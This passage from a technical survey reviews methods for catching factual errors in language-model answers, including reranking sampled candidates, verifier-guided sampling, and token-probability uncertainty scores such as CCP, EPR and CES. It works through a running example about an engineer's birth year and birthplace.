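Wan and colleagues used dialogue models of 117 million to 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Each model replied to a user with the help of a supplied passage, and a separate classifier judged whether the reply was faithful to the passage, not whether it was true. On the dataset the models had trained on, choosing among five candidates from the smallest model by mean log-probability raised the share of faithful replies from 91.2% to 97.6%, and choosing by agreement raised it to 95.7%. On TopicalChat, which was new to the models, the share rose only from 14.6% to 16.7% with mean log-probability and 15.1% with agreement.

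The method did less for summaries. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, Malon and Zhu (2024) had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarise news articles from two datasets and used an automatic NLI-based checker to score each summary's consistency with its article. Ranking by agreement scored 0.453 on one dataset and 0.358 on the other, compared with 0.448 and 0.378 for ordinary sampling and 0.464 and 0.380 for ranking by log-probability. Comparing each candidate with its source is more direct, and a later section covers it.

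Self-verification uses the model as its own judge. The system puts the question and a candidate into a new prompt, asks for a verdict and reads the probabilities of the two verdict tokens:

s(y) = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(incorrect))

A trained verifier is a separate model that has learned from solutions with labels. It estimates the probability that a solution is right, V(y | x) ≈ Pr(y is correct | x). Many verifiers judge one reasoning step at a time and multiply the results:

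V(y | x) = Πₜ V(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Ten steps scored at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60. This kind of verifier needs only the text, so it works with a black-box model, but it requires labelled training data and may be unreliable on subjects it wasn't trained on.

### Turning scores into a choice

Scores can also serve as weights in a vote:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ s(yᵢ) 1[aᵢ = a]

*Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) defines self-verification both as the probability above and as the odds p(correct) / p(incorrect). Both rank the candidates in the same order, so best-of-N returns the same answer with either, but a weighted vote can return different answers. Suppose self-verification gives each 1884 sample a probability of 0.6, each 1886 sample 0.8 and each 1879 sample 0.5.

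| Rule | 1884 (five samples) | 1886 (three) | 1879 (two) | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1884 |
| Vote weighted by probability | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1884 |
| Vote weighted by odds | 7.5 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 1886 |
| Best-of-N by either score | 0.6 or 1.5 | 0.8 or 4.0 | 0.5 or 1.0 | 1886 |

Converting probabilities to odds widens the differences near 1, so 0.9 becomes 9 and 0.99 becomes 99, and a few confident verdicts can outweigh many less confident ones. This helps only when the confident verdicts are right. If the 1879 samples had scored 0.8 and the 1886 samples 0.5, both the odds-weighted vote and best-of-N would have returned 1879, which is wrong and the least common of the three answers.

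Cheng and colleagues studied this dependence systematically by crossing four scores with three families of decoding methods. Besides self-verification, the scores were:

- the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks candidates as mean log-probability does;
- the probability of the whole answer raised to the fourth power;
- the ratio between the answer's probability with and without a stretch of reasoning or analysis in the prompt.

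The decoding families were best-of-N, voting, and sampling from a distribution that favours high scores. The last family included two samplers. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a complete answer, rewrites everything after a random point, and accepts the new version with probability min(1, s(new)/s(old)), where s is the score. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows 100 partial answers in parallel, and every 50 tokens it copies those with high scores and drops those with low ones. The tests used the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

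For the base model, an ordinary sample was correct 48.8% of the time. Self-verification raised that to 55.2% with MCMC but lowered it to 33.7% with SMC. SMC scores unfinished answers and can't recover a promising beginning once it has dropped it. The choice made little difference for the chat model, where every combination was correct between 80.0% and 82.2% of the time.

The fourth-power score worked well with MCMC, at 54.0% for the base model, but failed as a weight for votes because a modest difference in length can decide the result. For example, if two answers have an average log-probability of −0.2 per token, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 125, their total log-probabilities differ by 5. The fourth powers of their probabilities then differ by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the shorter answer decides the vote alone.

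Oddly, self-verification ranked candidates better when the prompt contained a countdown from 50 to 1 just before the verdict. In the base model, the top-ranked candidate was correct about nine percentage points more often with such filler than without it. The filler did not improve the ordering of the remaining candidates or the weighted vote.

We can't conclude much about factual claims from these results. A model can check a mathematical solution by redoing a step or testing whether the final number fits the problem. It can't check a birth year this way, and if it has learned 1884, it will probably accept 1884 when it reads it again. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable answers favour self-verification, and they tested only one small model family on one benchmark.

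### Learning to rank factual answers

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, come closer to the problem of facts. They drew 99 samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and HotpotQA, without giving the model any documents, and on MATH500. Instead of looking for one good score, they trained a small ranking model, built from decision trees, on five features of each distinct answer:

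- its length in characters;
- its share of the samples divided by the share of the most common answer;
- the distance between its embedding and the average embedding of all the answers, weighted by frequency;
- how far the least typical reasoning step strays from the rest of its own chain;
- how many intermediate points the chains that reach this answer have in common.

For Lindqvist, the second feature would be 1 for 1884, 0.6 for 1886 and 0.4 for 1879. A majority vote would use only this feature and choose 1884. The ranker can still choose 1886 if that answer scores well on other features that were associated with correct answers in training.

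With all 99 samples, the ranker's accuracy was higher than majority vote's by a relative 6.8% on PopQA, 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH500. If majority vote answered 30% of the questions correctly, a relative gain of 6.8% would mean the ranker answered 32% correctly. The ranker also needed fewer samples. On PopQA, it matched majority vote over about 35 samples with only ten, and with 18 it beat majority vote over all 99. Over most of the range of sample counts, it also beat a vote weighted by the model's own confidence.

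Some of the ranker's gains may come from the form of the answers. Answer length was one of the two features whose removal hurt performance most on both factual sets. Marina and colleagues included it because correct answers tend to be compact, such as a name or a number, while wrong ones more often contain leftover explanation. This pattern is useful on quiz questions but a poor guide elsewhere. Their accuracy measure, however, favors longer answers because it counts an answer as correct if the reference appears anywhere in it, so an answer that lists several names could pass. Rankers trained on one factual set worked reasonably well on the other but lost much of their accuracy on mathematics. Even with the ranker, accuracy remained far below oracle accuracy.

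All five features come from the samples, so they add no outside knowledge. Salnikov and colleagues add outside knowledge from Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as a graph. For each candidate, their system finds the shortest paths in the graph between the candidate and the things named in the question, merges these paths into a subgraph, and writes the subgraph out as text. For a question about a star of *Titanic* born in Los Angeles, the text for Leonardo DiCaprio includes "place of birth, Los Angeles" and "cast member". A small language model, fine-tuned on questions with known answers, then scores the candidate from the question and this text.

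Mintaka, the main test set, consists of complex questions that come labeled with the Wikidata entries they refer to. The table shows the percentage of questions whose top-ranked answer was correct.

| Candidates from | Model's own order | Majority vote | Prompted ranker, no graph | Trained reranker, no graph | Best trained reranker with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 24.0 | 22.1 | 41.4 | 36.6 | 39.0 |
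| Mistral | 46.6 | 42.3 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 51.5 |
| Mixtral | 51.7 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 52.7 |

The graph reranker beats the model's own order by 15 points for the weak T5-Large, five for Mistral and one for Mixtral. Most of the gain doesn't come from the graph, since the same reranker without it was only 0.6 to 2.4 points behind. The last column also reports the best of several versions on the test data, which slightly inflates its figures. Qwen2.5 7B, a general language model, did about as well when Salnikov and colleagues simply prompted it to rank the candidates, and it did better for T5-Large. The choice of ranker matters a great deal, though. When Mistral did the ranking instead of Qwen, the top answer among Mistral's candidates was right only 38.4% of the time, far less often than in the original order.

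On a second dataset, MKQA, the system itself had to identify which Wikidata entries a question referred to. With T5-Large's candidates, the trained reranker with graph text got 8.9% right, against 9.3% for the model's own order, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The graph text can contain hallucinations when a neural network writes it. For example, one text wrongly listed DiCaprio as playing Jack Sparrow in *Titanic*. Plain lists of facts from the graph mostly worked better than fluent sentences.

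### Checking the claims that candidates share

Candidate answers to a question often address the same claims. Three of the Lindqvist samples state that she was born in 1886 and seven imply that she wasn't, so looking up that claim once helps assess all ten. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in Best-of-Evidence, which extracts claims from the 16 candidates and records which candidates assert or deny each one. It has a limited budget for checking claims, so it picks the check with the largest expected effect on the final choice per unit of budget.

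In the best case, 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, and six claim checks identify the correct candidate. Checking whole candidates one at a time would take 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of finding it.

Real checks make mistakes, so the system weights each one by a discrimination index κ, where 0.5 means that the check does nothing to separate correct candidates from incorrect ones. With logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), a result in a candidate's favour changes its score s as follows:

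logit(new s) = logit(old s) + logit(κ)

A result against it subtracts the same amount. A candidate that starts at 0.5 thus moves to κ after one favourable check.

The four test sets contained medical questions about images. A vision-language model with 30 billion parameters generated the candidate answers, and one with 235 billion checked the claims. With the full budget, Best-of-Evidence beat majority vote by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, a margin clearly above zero on two sets. Checking randomly chosen claims did about as well on three of the four sets.

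Weak checks are the most likely reason for the small gains. When the larger model judged single claims from the whole image, κ was between 0.50 and 0.54, so a favourable result raised a score of 0.5 to 0.54 at most. Its judgements of whole answers were better, with κ between 0.61 and 0.72, but used twice as much of the budget. Zhang and colleagues also estimated κ on the same questions they used for the test, so the gains might be even smaller on new questions. A reliable register of engineers would be a far better check for Lindqvist's birth year, but the system would then be verifying facts against evidence and would need the samples only to identify claims to look up.

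### Steering the samples with a verifier

All the methods so far except SMC and MCMC wait until the candidates are complete. Fadeeva and colleagues use a trained verifier earlier, while the model is still writing. The model proposes the next step of its reasoning, and the system accepts it with probability

w = V^α × Q^α

V is the estimated probability that the step is correct, and Q is the estimated probability that an answer continuing from it will be right. The second estimate matters because a model can keep restating the problem without making a mistake or any progress. The exponent α controls how strictly the system applies the two estimates. After rejecting five steps, the system picks one of them at random, favoring those with a higher w. It builds five complete solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

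On the five reasoning sets, with a verifier of seven billion parameters, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 56.2 |
| Vote weighted by the verifier, 25 samples | 59.4 |
| Beam search by step score | 46.0 |
| Beam search by predicted outcome, then a vote | 60.7 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1 |

Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions. On science questions, beam search guided by the step score alone did worse than a single unguided sample, lowering accuracy from 56.0% to 44.8% while using over thirty times as many tokens. The verifier was trained on mathematics, and on the MATH set the same search raised accuracy from 70.6% to 77.4%. Random acceptance is less vulnerable to scoring errors, because a step with a wrongly low score may still be kept.

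Fadeeva and colleagues proved that the procedure samples exactly from the intended distribution if it accepts one of the five proposals and the estimates are exact. They describe rejecting all five as relatively infrequent, but this happened in about 46% of steps at α = 1, and in up to 71% with stricter settings. The evidence for the method's advantage therefore comes from the experiments, which all used reasoning problems with short final answers. The verifier did most of the computing in these experiments.

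### Assembling an answer from parts

The best sentences for a long answer may be spread across several samples, so choosing one whole sample means accepting its errors too. Three methods from 2024 instead combine parts of different samples.

Malon and Zhu proposed Sample and Select, which builds an answer one sentence at a time. The system samples several versions of the next sentence, scores them, appends the best to the answer, and samples again from there. A sentence sᵢ of length |sᵢ| gets the average, over its tokens w, of the number of other samples that contain the token:

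score(sᵢ) = (1/|sᵢ|) Σ_w Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1[w occurs in sⱼ]

Sentences without a subject and a verb score zero. The method needs only text, provided the interface lets the user continue a partial answer.

On the first of the two news datasets, Llama 2 summaries written this way had an NLI-based consistency score of 0.619, compared with 0.474 for beam search, the best of the standard decoding methods. Most of this gain depended on sampling each new sentence as a continuation of the ones already chosen. When Malon and Zhu instead picked sentences from complete, independent samples, the score was 0.510. On a second automatic measure, based on questions and answers, the method scored barely better than beam search for Llama 2 and worse for Mistral.

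Human raters then judged the summaries of 50 articles. On the first dataset, they found no error in 74.7% of the sentences from Sample and Select and 69.0% of those from beam search. On the second, the figures were 74.1% and 73.9%, and Sample and Select produced fewer unsupported sentences but more that contradicted the article (2.5%, against 0.8% for beam search). The automatic score showed a large improvement on both datasets, but the human ratings showed a clear improvement only on the first and almost none on the second.

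Self-endorsement works with facts instead of sentences. It extracts the facts from each sampled response, asks the model whether the other responses support them, and uses the share of support as a score:

e(f) = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ 1[yⱼ supports f]

Here f is a fact from one response, and the sum runs over the other N − 1 responses. The system can select the response whose facts have the most support or write a new one from the well-supported facts. In the Lindqvist case, seven of the nine other samples would support each claim about the Orsa bridge, and all nine would support each claim about Uppsala.

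Integrative decoding combines the samples at every token. It makes N copies of the prompt, puts a different earlier sample in front of each, and has the model predict the next token for all of them in parallel. The next token is the one with the highest combined log-probability:

yₜ = argmax_v Σₖ log p(v | rₖ, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here rₖ is the k-th earlier sample and v is a candidate token. The system doesn't need to extract facts or compare texts, but it does need the token probabilities for every copy at every step. This makes it a gray-box method that few commercial interfaces can support.

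All three methods reward agreement, so they tend to keep a falsehood that every sample repeats, just as a vote does.

### How reranking fails

More samples help only if the model sometimes produces the right answer. An answer with probability 0.3 is almost sure to appear among ten samples, but one with probability 0.001 has less than a 10% chance of appearing among a hundred. If the model has firmly learned a wrong fact, the right answer may be even less likely.

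A larger N also gives a flawed scorer more chances to select a wrong answer. Suppose one sample in a hundred is a wrong answer that gets the top score, perhaps because it is unusually elaborate. Best-of-N returns such an answer about 10% of the time with ten samples and 63% of the time with a hundred. A majority vote would hardly be affected, since the odd answer gets a single vote. Marina and colleagues found that selection by stable rank, a white-box score that measures how widely a response's hidden states spread out, sometimes got worse as they added samples, because elaborate wrong answers can have an unusually wide spread. The verifier-guided beam searches of Fadeeva and colleagues also got worse with a larger budget on subjects outside the verifier's training.

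Voting does not fully protect against a scorer's errors if the votes are weighted by its scores. On logic puzzles, weighting five votes by the mathematics verifier's scores gave 51.4%, compared with 54.6% for an unweighted vote.

Agreement scores can also favour less specific answers. If a checker counts how many samples entail a candidate, the eight Lindqvist samples that give 1884 or 1886 all entail "born in the 1880s", but only five entail "born in 1884". The vaguer answer is true here, and many users would prefer it to a precise but wrong one. But all ten samples entail "born in the nineteenth century", which is hardly useful. Requiring entailment in both directions, as semantic entropy does, removes the advantage of vaguer answers.

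Sample and Select has the same tendency. For example, ten samples might have the form "She was born in Uppsala in 1884", with the year varying as before, while an eleventh is just "She was born in Uppsala". Every word of the short sentence appears in all ten others, so it scores 10. The version with 1884 scores (6 × 10 + 4) / 7, or 9.1. The method therefore selects the short sentence, which omits the doubtful year but still gives a false birthplace.

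Finally, reranking always returns an answer, and a ranking within one question can put the least bad candidate first without any sign that it is bad. The ranker of Marina and colleagues could not have learned to recognize this case, because they excluded from its training every question for which all the candidates were wrong. A score with the same meaning across questions, such as a well-calibrated probability of being correct, allows the system to decline to answer when the best score is below a set minimum. Vote shares are a weak substitute because a wrong answer can win every vote, as Uppsala does with ten out of ten.

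## Flagging uncertain words from token probabilities

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. With token probabilities, a checker can often flag uncertain words from a single answer, because the probabilities show what else the model might have written at each step. Suppose the year in the Lindqvist answer is one token, and the model gave 1884 a probability of 0.5, 1886 a probability of 0.3 and 1879 a probability of 0.2. The token entropy is then 1.03 nats, the same as the semantic entropy estimated from ten samples.

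Token probabilities can also reveal uncertainty that a small set of samples misses. If the model gave Uppsala a probability of 0.9 and Gävle 0.1, ten samples would all contain Uppsala about 35% of the time, and their semantic entropy would be zero. The token entropy would be 0.33 whatever the samples were. But if the model gave Uppsala 0.999, the token entropy would also be close to zero, and neither method would flag the error.

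### From one token to a whole claim

The simplest risk score for a token is its negative log-probability, −ln p, which is 0.69 for 1884. It depends only on the probability of the token the model wrote, while entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the interface returns only the top two candidates, the entropy sum for the year includes only their terms and comes to 0.71. Some checkers first rescale the returned probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 0.66 here. If the interface returns only one candidate, the rescaled entropy is always zero.

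Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues worked out how much entropy a short list of candidates can miss. If the software samples only from the top S tokens, the interface returns K of them, and the rest have a total probability of Q, the missing entropy in bits is at most

Q × log₂((S − K) / Q)

They measured Q on 180,000 tokens from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, with S = 50. With ten candidates, the median Q was below 0.0001, so a typical token loses less than 0.002 bits. A very uncertain token can lose more, up to about 0.48 bits when Q is 0.05.

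Names, dates and claims often span several tokens, so the checker has to combine the tokens' scores. Suppose the model writes the year 1884 as "18", "8", "4". With the same probabilities for whole years as before, "8" has a probability of 0.8 after "18", and "4" has a probability of 0.625 after "188".

| Score | Year as one token | Year as three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the product of the probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 |
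| Mean negative log-probability | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Highest token entropy | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Mean token entropy | 1.03 | 0.39 |

The product is the only score that doesn't depend on how the model splits the year, but it penalises long claims. The split affects the averages most because the near-certain "18" raises them. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, preferred the lowest probability for this reason. When naming the US president, a model may give "Joe" a low probability, but once it has written "Joe", it is almost certain to continue with "Biden". In the paper's tests, the lowest probability detected false concepts better than the ordinary or geometric mean.

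### Doubt about wording and doubt about facts

High entropy does not always reflect uncertainty about a fact. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty in the next word. The probability may be split between things to mention next, such as a person's year of graduation or field of study, between wordings, such as "art" and "painting", or between conflicting facts, such as "painting" and "sculpture" as the field of study. Only the third suggests an error.

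Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate this factual doubt. For each word, the checker takes the model's top ten alternatives, substitutes each into the text so far, and uses an NLI model to compare the new text with the original. An alternative that entails the original counts as another wording of the same fact, one that contradicts it counts as a rival fact, and a neutral one counts as a change of subject, which the checker ignores:

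CCP(word) = Σ p(entailing alternatives) / Σ p(entailing or contradicting alternatives)

The entailing alternatives include the original word. Function words such as "in" get a CCP of 1. A claim's risk score is one minus the product of its words' CCPs.

For example, suppose the model gives "Uppsala" 0.40, "1884" 0.30, "1886" 0.18 and "1879" 0.12 after "Lindqvist was born in". The token entropy is 1.29, partly because the model could state either a place or a year. If it writes "1884", "Uppsala" is neutral and is excluded, so the CCP is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. If it writes "Uppsala", all the years are excluded and the CCP is 1, although the token's own probability was only 0.4. This correctly removes the uncertainty about whether to mention a place or a year, but it also gives the birthplace the lowest possible risk even though it is false.

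Fadeeva and colleagues had several models write biographies of 100 famous people, then labelled the claims with FactScore, an automatic checker that looks claims up in Wikipedia. For three open models, CCP had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for one minus the product of the probabilities. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 0.58 and 0.54, possibly because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives. On 100 claims that people labelled by hand, CCP reached 0.78 and FactScore 0.72, but that sample is too small to show that CCP is better than looking claims up. FactScore's labels matched the human ones only 77% of the time, so labelling errors also make the main results less certain.

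CCP's NLI model added only 3% to 8% to the running time. This excludes the GPT-4 calls that split each biography into claims and the work of matching the claims to the original tokens. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) is a more recent method for scoring the uncertainty of claims.

A simpler remedy is to score only the words that carry facts. Varshney and colleagues prompted a model to list the important concepts in each sentence, such as names, dates and places, and ignored the remaining tokens. With each sentence scored by its lowest token probability, ignoring those tokens raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.57 to 0.62. Random scoring would have given about 0.48, because nearly half the sentences were false.

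### Over-flagging on HalluEntity

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores can locate the false words in a long text. Their dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 ChatGPT-written biographies, divided into 18,785 short units, about 15% of which are false. They call these units entities, although many are ordinary words. The token probabilities came from 17 open models, not from ChatGPT.

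Two of the five scores compared take context into account. SAR weights a token's negative log-probability by how much the sentence's embedding changes without that token. Focus only scores keywords such as names, and adjusts for how rare each word is. It also uses attention weights to carry uncertainty from earlier words to later ones, which makes it a white-box method. The table shows the results with Llama 3 8B, using the threshold for each score that best balances precision and recall. The last column follows from precision, recall and the 15% error rate.

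| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Share of entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 62% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 76% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 29% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 26% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that scores based on individual token probabilities over-predict hallucinations. The scores do over-predict at these thresholds, but partly because the thresholds were chosen to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.26 on this dataset, and the best threshold for CCP flagged everything. A stricter threshold would flag fewer words, but an AUROC of 0.57 means that the selection would be little better than chance.

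The test may also be unfair to CCP, which did better in its original experiments, where each model scored its own text. But people checking text from a service that returns no probabilities also have to rely on a second model, so the HalluEntity results are the relevant ones for them.

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Focus was the best score in every model family, and larger models mostly improved the results by less than 0.01. The exception was Gemma 2, where the 27-billion-parameter version using Focus beat the 9-billion one by 0.12 in AUROC.

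Part of the problem is that models tend to be least certain about the first few words of a sentence, which could begin in many ways. But only 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 36% of the last six. Flagging words by negative log-probability therefore produces most of its false alarms near the beginning and misses more errors near the end. Focus corrects for this by carrying uncertainty from earlier words to later ones, but it also flags true words that follow uncertain ones.

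Restricting the score to names doesn't solve the problem either, because a correct name can be hard to predict. Focus flagged "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale* in a passage where both were accurate. All five scores did poorly on biographies with few errors, with F1 around 0.2.

### Checking doubtful concepts while the model writes

A score that flags too much can still be useful for deciding what to look up. Varshney and colleagues built a pipeline around this idea in 2023. It works on one sentence at a time:

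1. The model writes a sentence and lists its key concepts.
2. The system scores each concept by its lowest token probability and selects those below a threshold.
3. For each selected concept, starting with the least certain, the model writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"
4. The system searches the web, and the model answers the question from the results.
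5. If the answer contradicts the sentence, the model rewrites the sentence using the search results.
6. The system adds the sentence to the text, and the model continues from there.

The researchers tested the pipeline on a long-superseded version of GPT-3.5, so the numbers are of historical interest. The model wrote about 150 topics, and the researchers checked the first five sentences of each text by hand. The pipeline reduced the share of hallucinated sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%.

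Much of the system's success at detecting false concepts comes from the web search. In the separate test of detection, which checked every concept regardless of probability, the system with web search found 88% of the false ones with a precision of 58%. When the model answered the same questions from memory, it found only 46%, with a precision of 48%. The token probabilities mainly reduce the number of searches, and a system without access to them can check every concept or choose some by another rule.

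Precision was low, but false alarms did little harm because the rewriting step introduced an error into only 3% of the correct sentences that the system had flagged. It fixed 57.6% of the false ones. Some repairs removed only one of several errors, and others made a sentence true but irrelevant. For example, in a text about a Harry S. Kennedy, the model wrote that he had been the 35th US president, and the repaired sentence was about John F. Kennedy.

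These rates don't fully explain the overall improvement. The system detected 86% of false sentences, and fixing 57.6% of those would leave about 24% of all sentences false, but only 14.5% were. The difference probably comes from correcting errors before the model continues, since a false sentence made further false sentences more likely. A system that checks only the complete text can't prevent these later errors.

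In a smaller test, GPT-3.5 answered 50 questions that require combining several facts. It got 54% wrong on its own, 38% with search results for the whole question, and 26% when the pipeline checked each step of its answer.

### One score for the whole answer

If the aim is only to decide whether to trust a short answer, a checker can skip concepts and claims and summarise the entropies of all the tokens. The Entropy Production Rate (EPR) of Moslonka and colleagues is their average. With p_kj as the probability of the k-th most likely candidate at position j, and n tokens in the answer:

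s_kj = −p_kj log₂ p_kj

EPR = (1/n) Σⱼ Σₖ s_kj

An average can hide a single doubtful fact. If an answer has 40 tokens, 39 with an entropy of 0.05 and one with 1.5, the average is only 0.09. The learned version, WEPR, therefore adds the highest value at each rank and gives every rank its own weight:

WEPR = (1/n) Σⱼ (β₀ + Σₖ βₖ s_kj) + Σₖ γₖ maxⱼ s_kj

Logistic regression fits the weights β and γ to answers labelled correct or incorrect. The expression in brackets can also score each token, so an interface can highlight uncertain words while the model generates text.

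Moslonka and colleagues tested both scores on four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, with 15 candidates per token. They trained WEPR only on TriviaQA and applied it to a second question set and to 50 questions about a company's annual report. The annual-report test measured how well the detector identified answers that the model had written without the relevant pages. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models.

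| Test | SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | EPR | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.70–0.81 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.82–0.86 |
| WebQuestions | 0.59–0.66 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Missing pages | 0.64–0.80 | 0.73–0.91 | 0.82–0.94 |

So one answer was enough to match or beat ten samples in most cases, and computing the score takes microseconds. The comparison used the embedding variant of SelfCheckGPT, which was weaker than the NLI and prompt variants in the original study, so it somewhat favours EPR. WEPR's drop from TriviaQA to WebQuestions also shows that a detector that does well on its training questions may do much worse on others. In the one model with detailed results on the effect of K, accuracy levelled off at about eight to ten candidates.

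The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) propose in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, also combines the average with the maximum, but it needs no learned weights. The checker first collects the token entropies from a set of correct answers. F(z) is the share of them that are at or below z. A new answer with average entropy h̄ and highest entropy h_max then gets

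CES = √( F(h̄) × F(h_max) )

If the average exceeds 70% of the reference entropies and the maximum exceeds 96%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.96), or 0.82. Without labels, the checker can build F from all answers, as long as most are correct.

Villani and colleagues ran ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. The entropies from correct and false answers differed in shape as well as in average, and this difference was statistically significant in all 80. It was also small. The gap between the two cumulative distributions, at its widest point, had a median of only 0.10. Averaging the published AUROCs over the eight question sets gives:

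| Model | CES, no labels | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.637 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.578 | 0.640 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability, so it ranks answers in the same order as that simpler score. CES beats it by about 0.005, and even this gain may not carry over to new data, because CES was calibrated and tested on the same 500 answers. A small gain is to be expected, because F never decreases, so applying it to the average entropy alone can't reverse the order of any two answers. Only adding the maximum can improve the ranking. F's practical benefit is that it puts scores from different models on a common scale from 0 to 1.

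Villani and colleagues also proved that the test's error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the entropies within an answer are independent draws from one distribution, which is only approximately true of text. It also assumes that false answers have different entropies from correct ones, so it does not cover falsehoods that a model has learned and states confidently. They report that the score is weak for answers of fewer than ten tokens, and many factual answers are that short.

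### Combining token probabilities with samples

Token probabilities and disagreement among samples sometimes fail on different questions. Pawar and colleagues looked at questions where all the sampled answers fell into one semantic group, so that semantic entropy was zero. On six of their seven datasets, a token-based score was typically higher for the hallucinated answers in that group than for the correct ones. The score was still far from reliable, since between 21% and 56% of these hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer.

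That token-based score, which they call TopK, uses all N samples. It adds the average token entropy to the variance of the samples' mean log-probabilities ℓᵢ:

TopK = (1/N) Σᵢ Hᵢ + Var(ℓ₁ … ℓ_N)

CoCoA, an earlier method that they also tested, multiplies the uncertainty u of the main answer y by its average dissimilarity to the samples:

CoCoA = u(y) × (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − sim(y, yᵢ))

Multiplying the two factors can hide uncertainty in the token probabilities. For Lindqvist's birthplace, every sample matches the answer, so the second factor is zero and CoCoA is zero even if the model gave Uppsala a probability of only 0.9. TopK would still reflect that uncertainty.

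Two other methods train a classifier on labelled answers. Gated uses semantic entropy when the samples form several groups, and a classifier on token features when they form only one. Stacked gives a single classifier both semantic entropy and token features for every question.

Pawar and colleagues compared these methods on three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, and one of Meta's Llama models. The datasets had 30 to 200 questions each and included financial questions, reading comprehension and handwritten cheques. Across 26 combinations of model and dataset, a version of Stacked scored highest or tied for highest in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and a purely semantic score in one. The best version of Stacked was within 0.05 AUROC of the top score in 20 combinations.

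These results support using both signals when labelled answers are available, but they don't establish a best method, because on every dataset the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one competitor's. Stacked may also learn features of a dataset that have little to do with truth. On reading-comprehension questions with short answers, response length was the strongest feature in its group. TopK and CoCoA compute their scores without labelled answers, but the user still has to choose a threshold on representative data.

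### Which probabilities an interface returns

The number of candidates a provider returns per token can change. OpenAI's interface returned at most five when Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP (2024), and at most 20 when Moslonka and colleagues tested EPR. GPT-5.4 returned only one to Pawar and colleagues, so the entropy term in TopK was zero and the score consisted only of the variation between samples. TopK still had the highest AUROC on three of the seven datasets, but CCP could not work because it needs alternatives to compare.

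Going from one candidate to three raised TopK's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72 on one set of finance and law questions, but made almost no difference to Stacked on reading-comprehension questions. Knowing how many candidates a particular model returns therefore helps in choosing a method. Anyone who runs an open model can read the whole distribution. The probabilities usually describe the model at temperature 1, whatever temperature the user has set, so a low setting doesn't hide the model's uncertainty.

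Token probabilities are also harder to interpret for reasoning models when the provider hides the intermediate text. The probabilities of the visible answer are conditional on that text, where the model may have already chosen an answer. Suppose that 50% of a model's reasoning chains conclude that Lindqvist was born in 1884, 30% conclude 1886 and 20% conclude 1879, and that the model then writes its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The visible year will look almost certain whichever one it is, even though the chains disagree.

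This follows from a general property of entropy. If A is the answer, R the hidden reasoning and x the question, then

H(A | x) ≥ H(A | R, x)

The left side is the model's total uncertainty about the answer, and the right side is the average uncertainty that remains after the reasoning. A checker who sees only the final tokens can at best measure the remaining uncertainty. Drawing several complete answers, each with new reasoning, would recover the five, three and two in this example, so repeated sampling may be worth the extra computation for such models even when token probabilities are available. The experiments on EPR and CES don't show how large this effect is, because they used short answers without extended reasoning.

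## Testing whether a source supports a claim

Repeated samples and token probabilities both measure the model's uncertainty, so they miss a false birthplace that the model gives with high confidence. Checking the answer against a source can catch the error. If the user has the register entry for Mara Lindqvist, a checker can take the entry as the premise and each claim in the answer as a hypothesis. The entry entails the claim about the Orsa bridge but contradicts the year 1884 and the birthplace Uppsala, so the checker can flag Uppsala even though all ten samples gave it.

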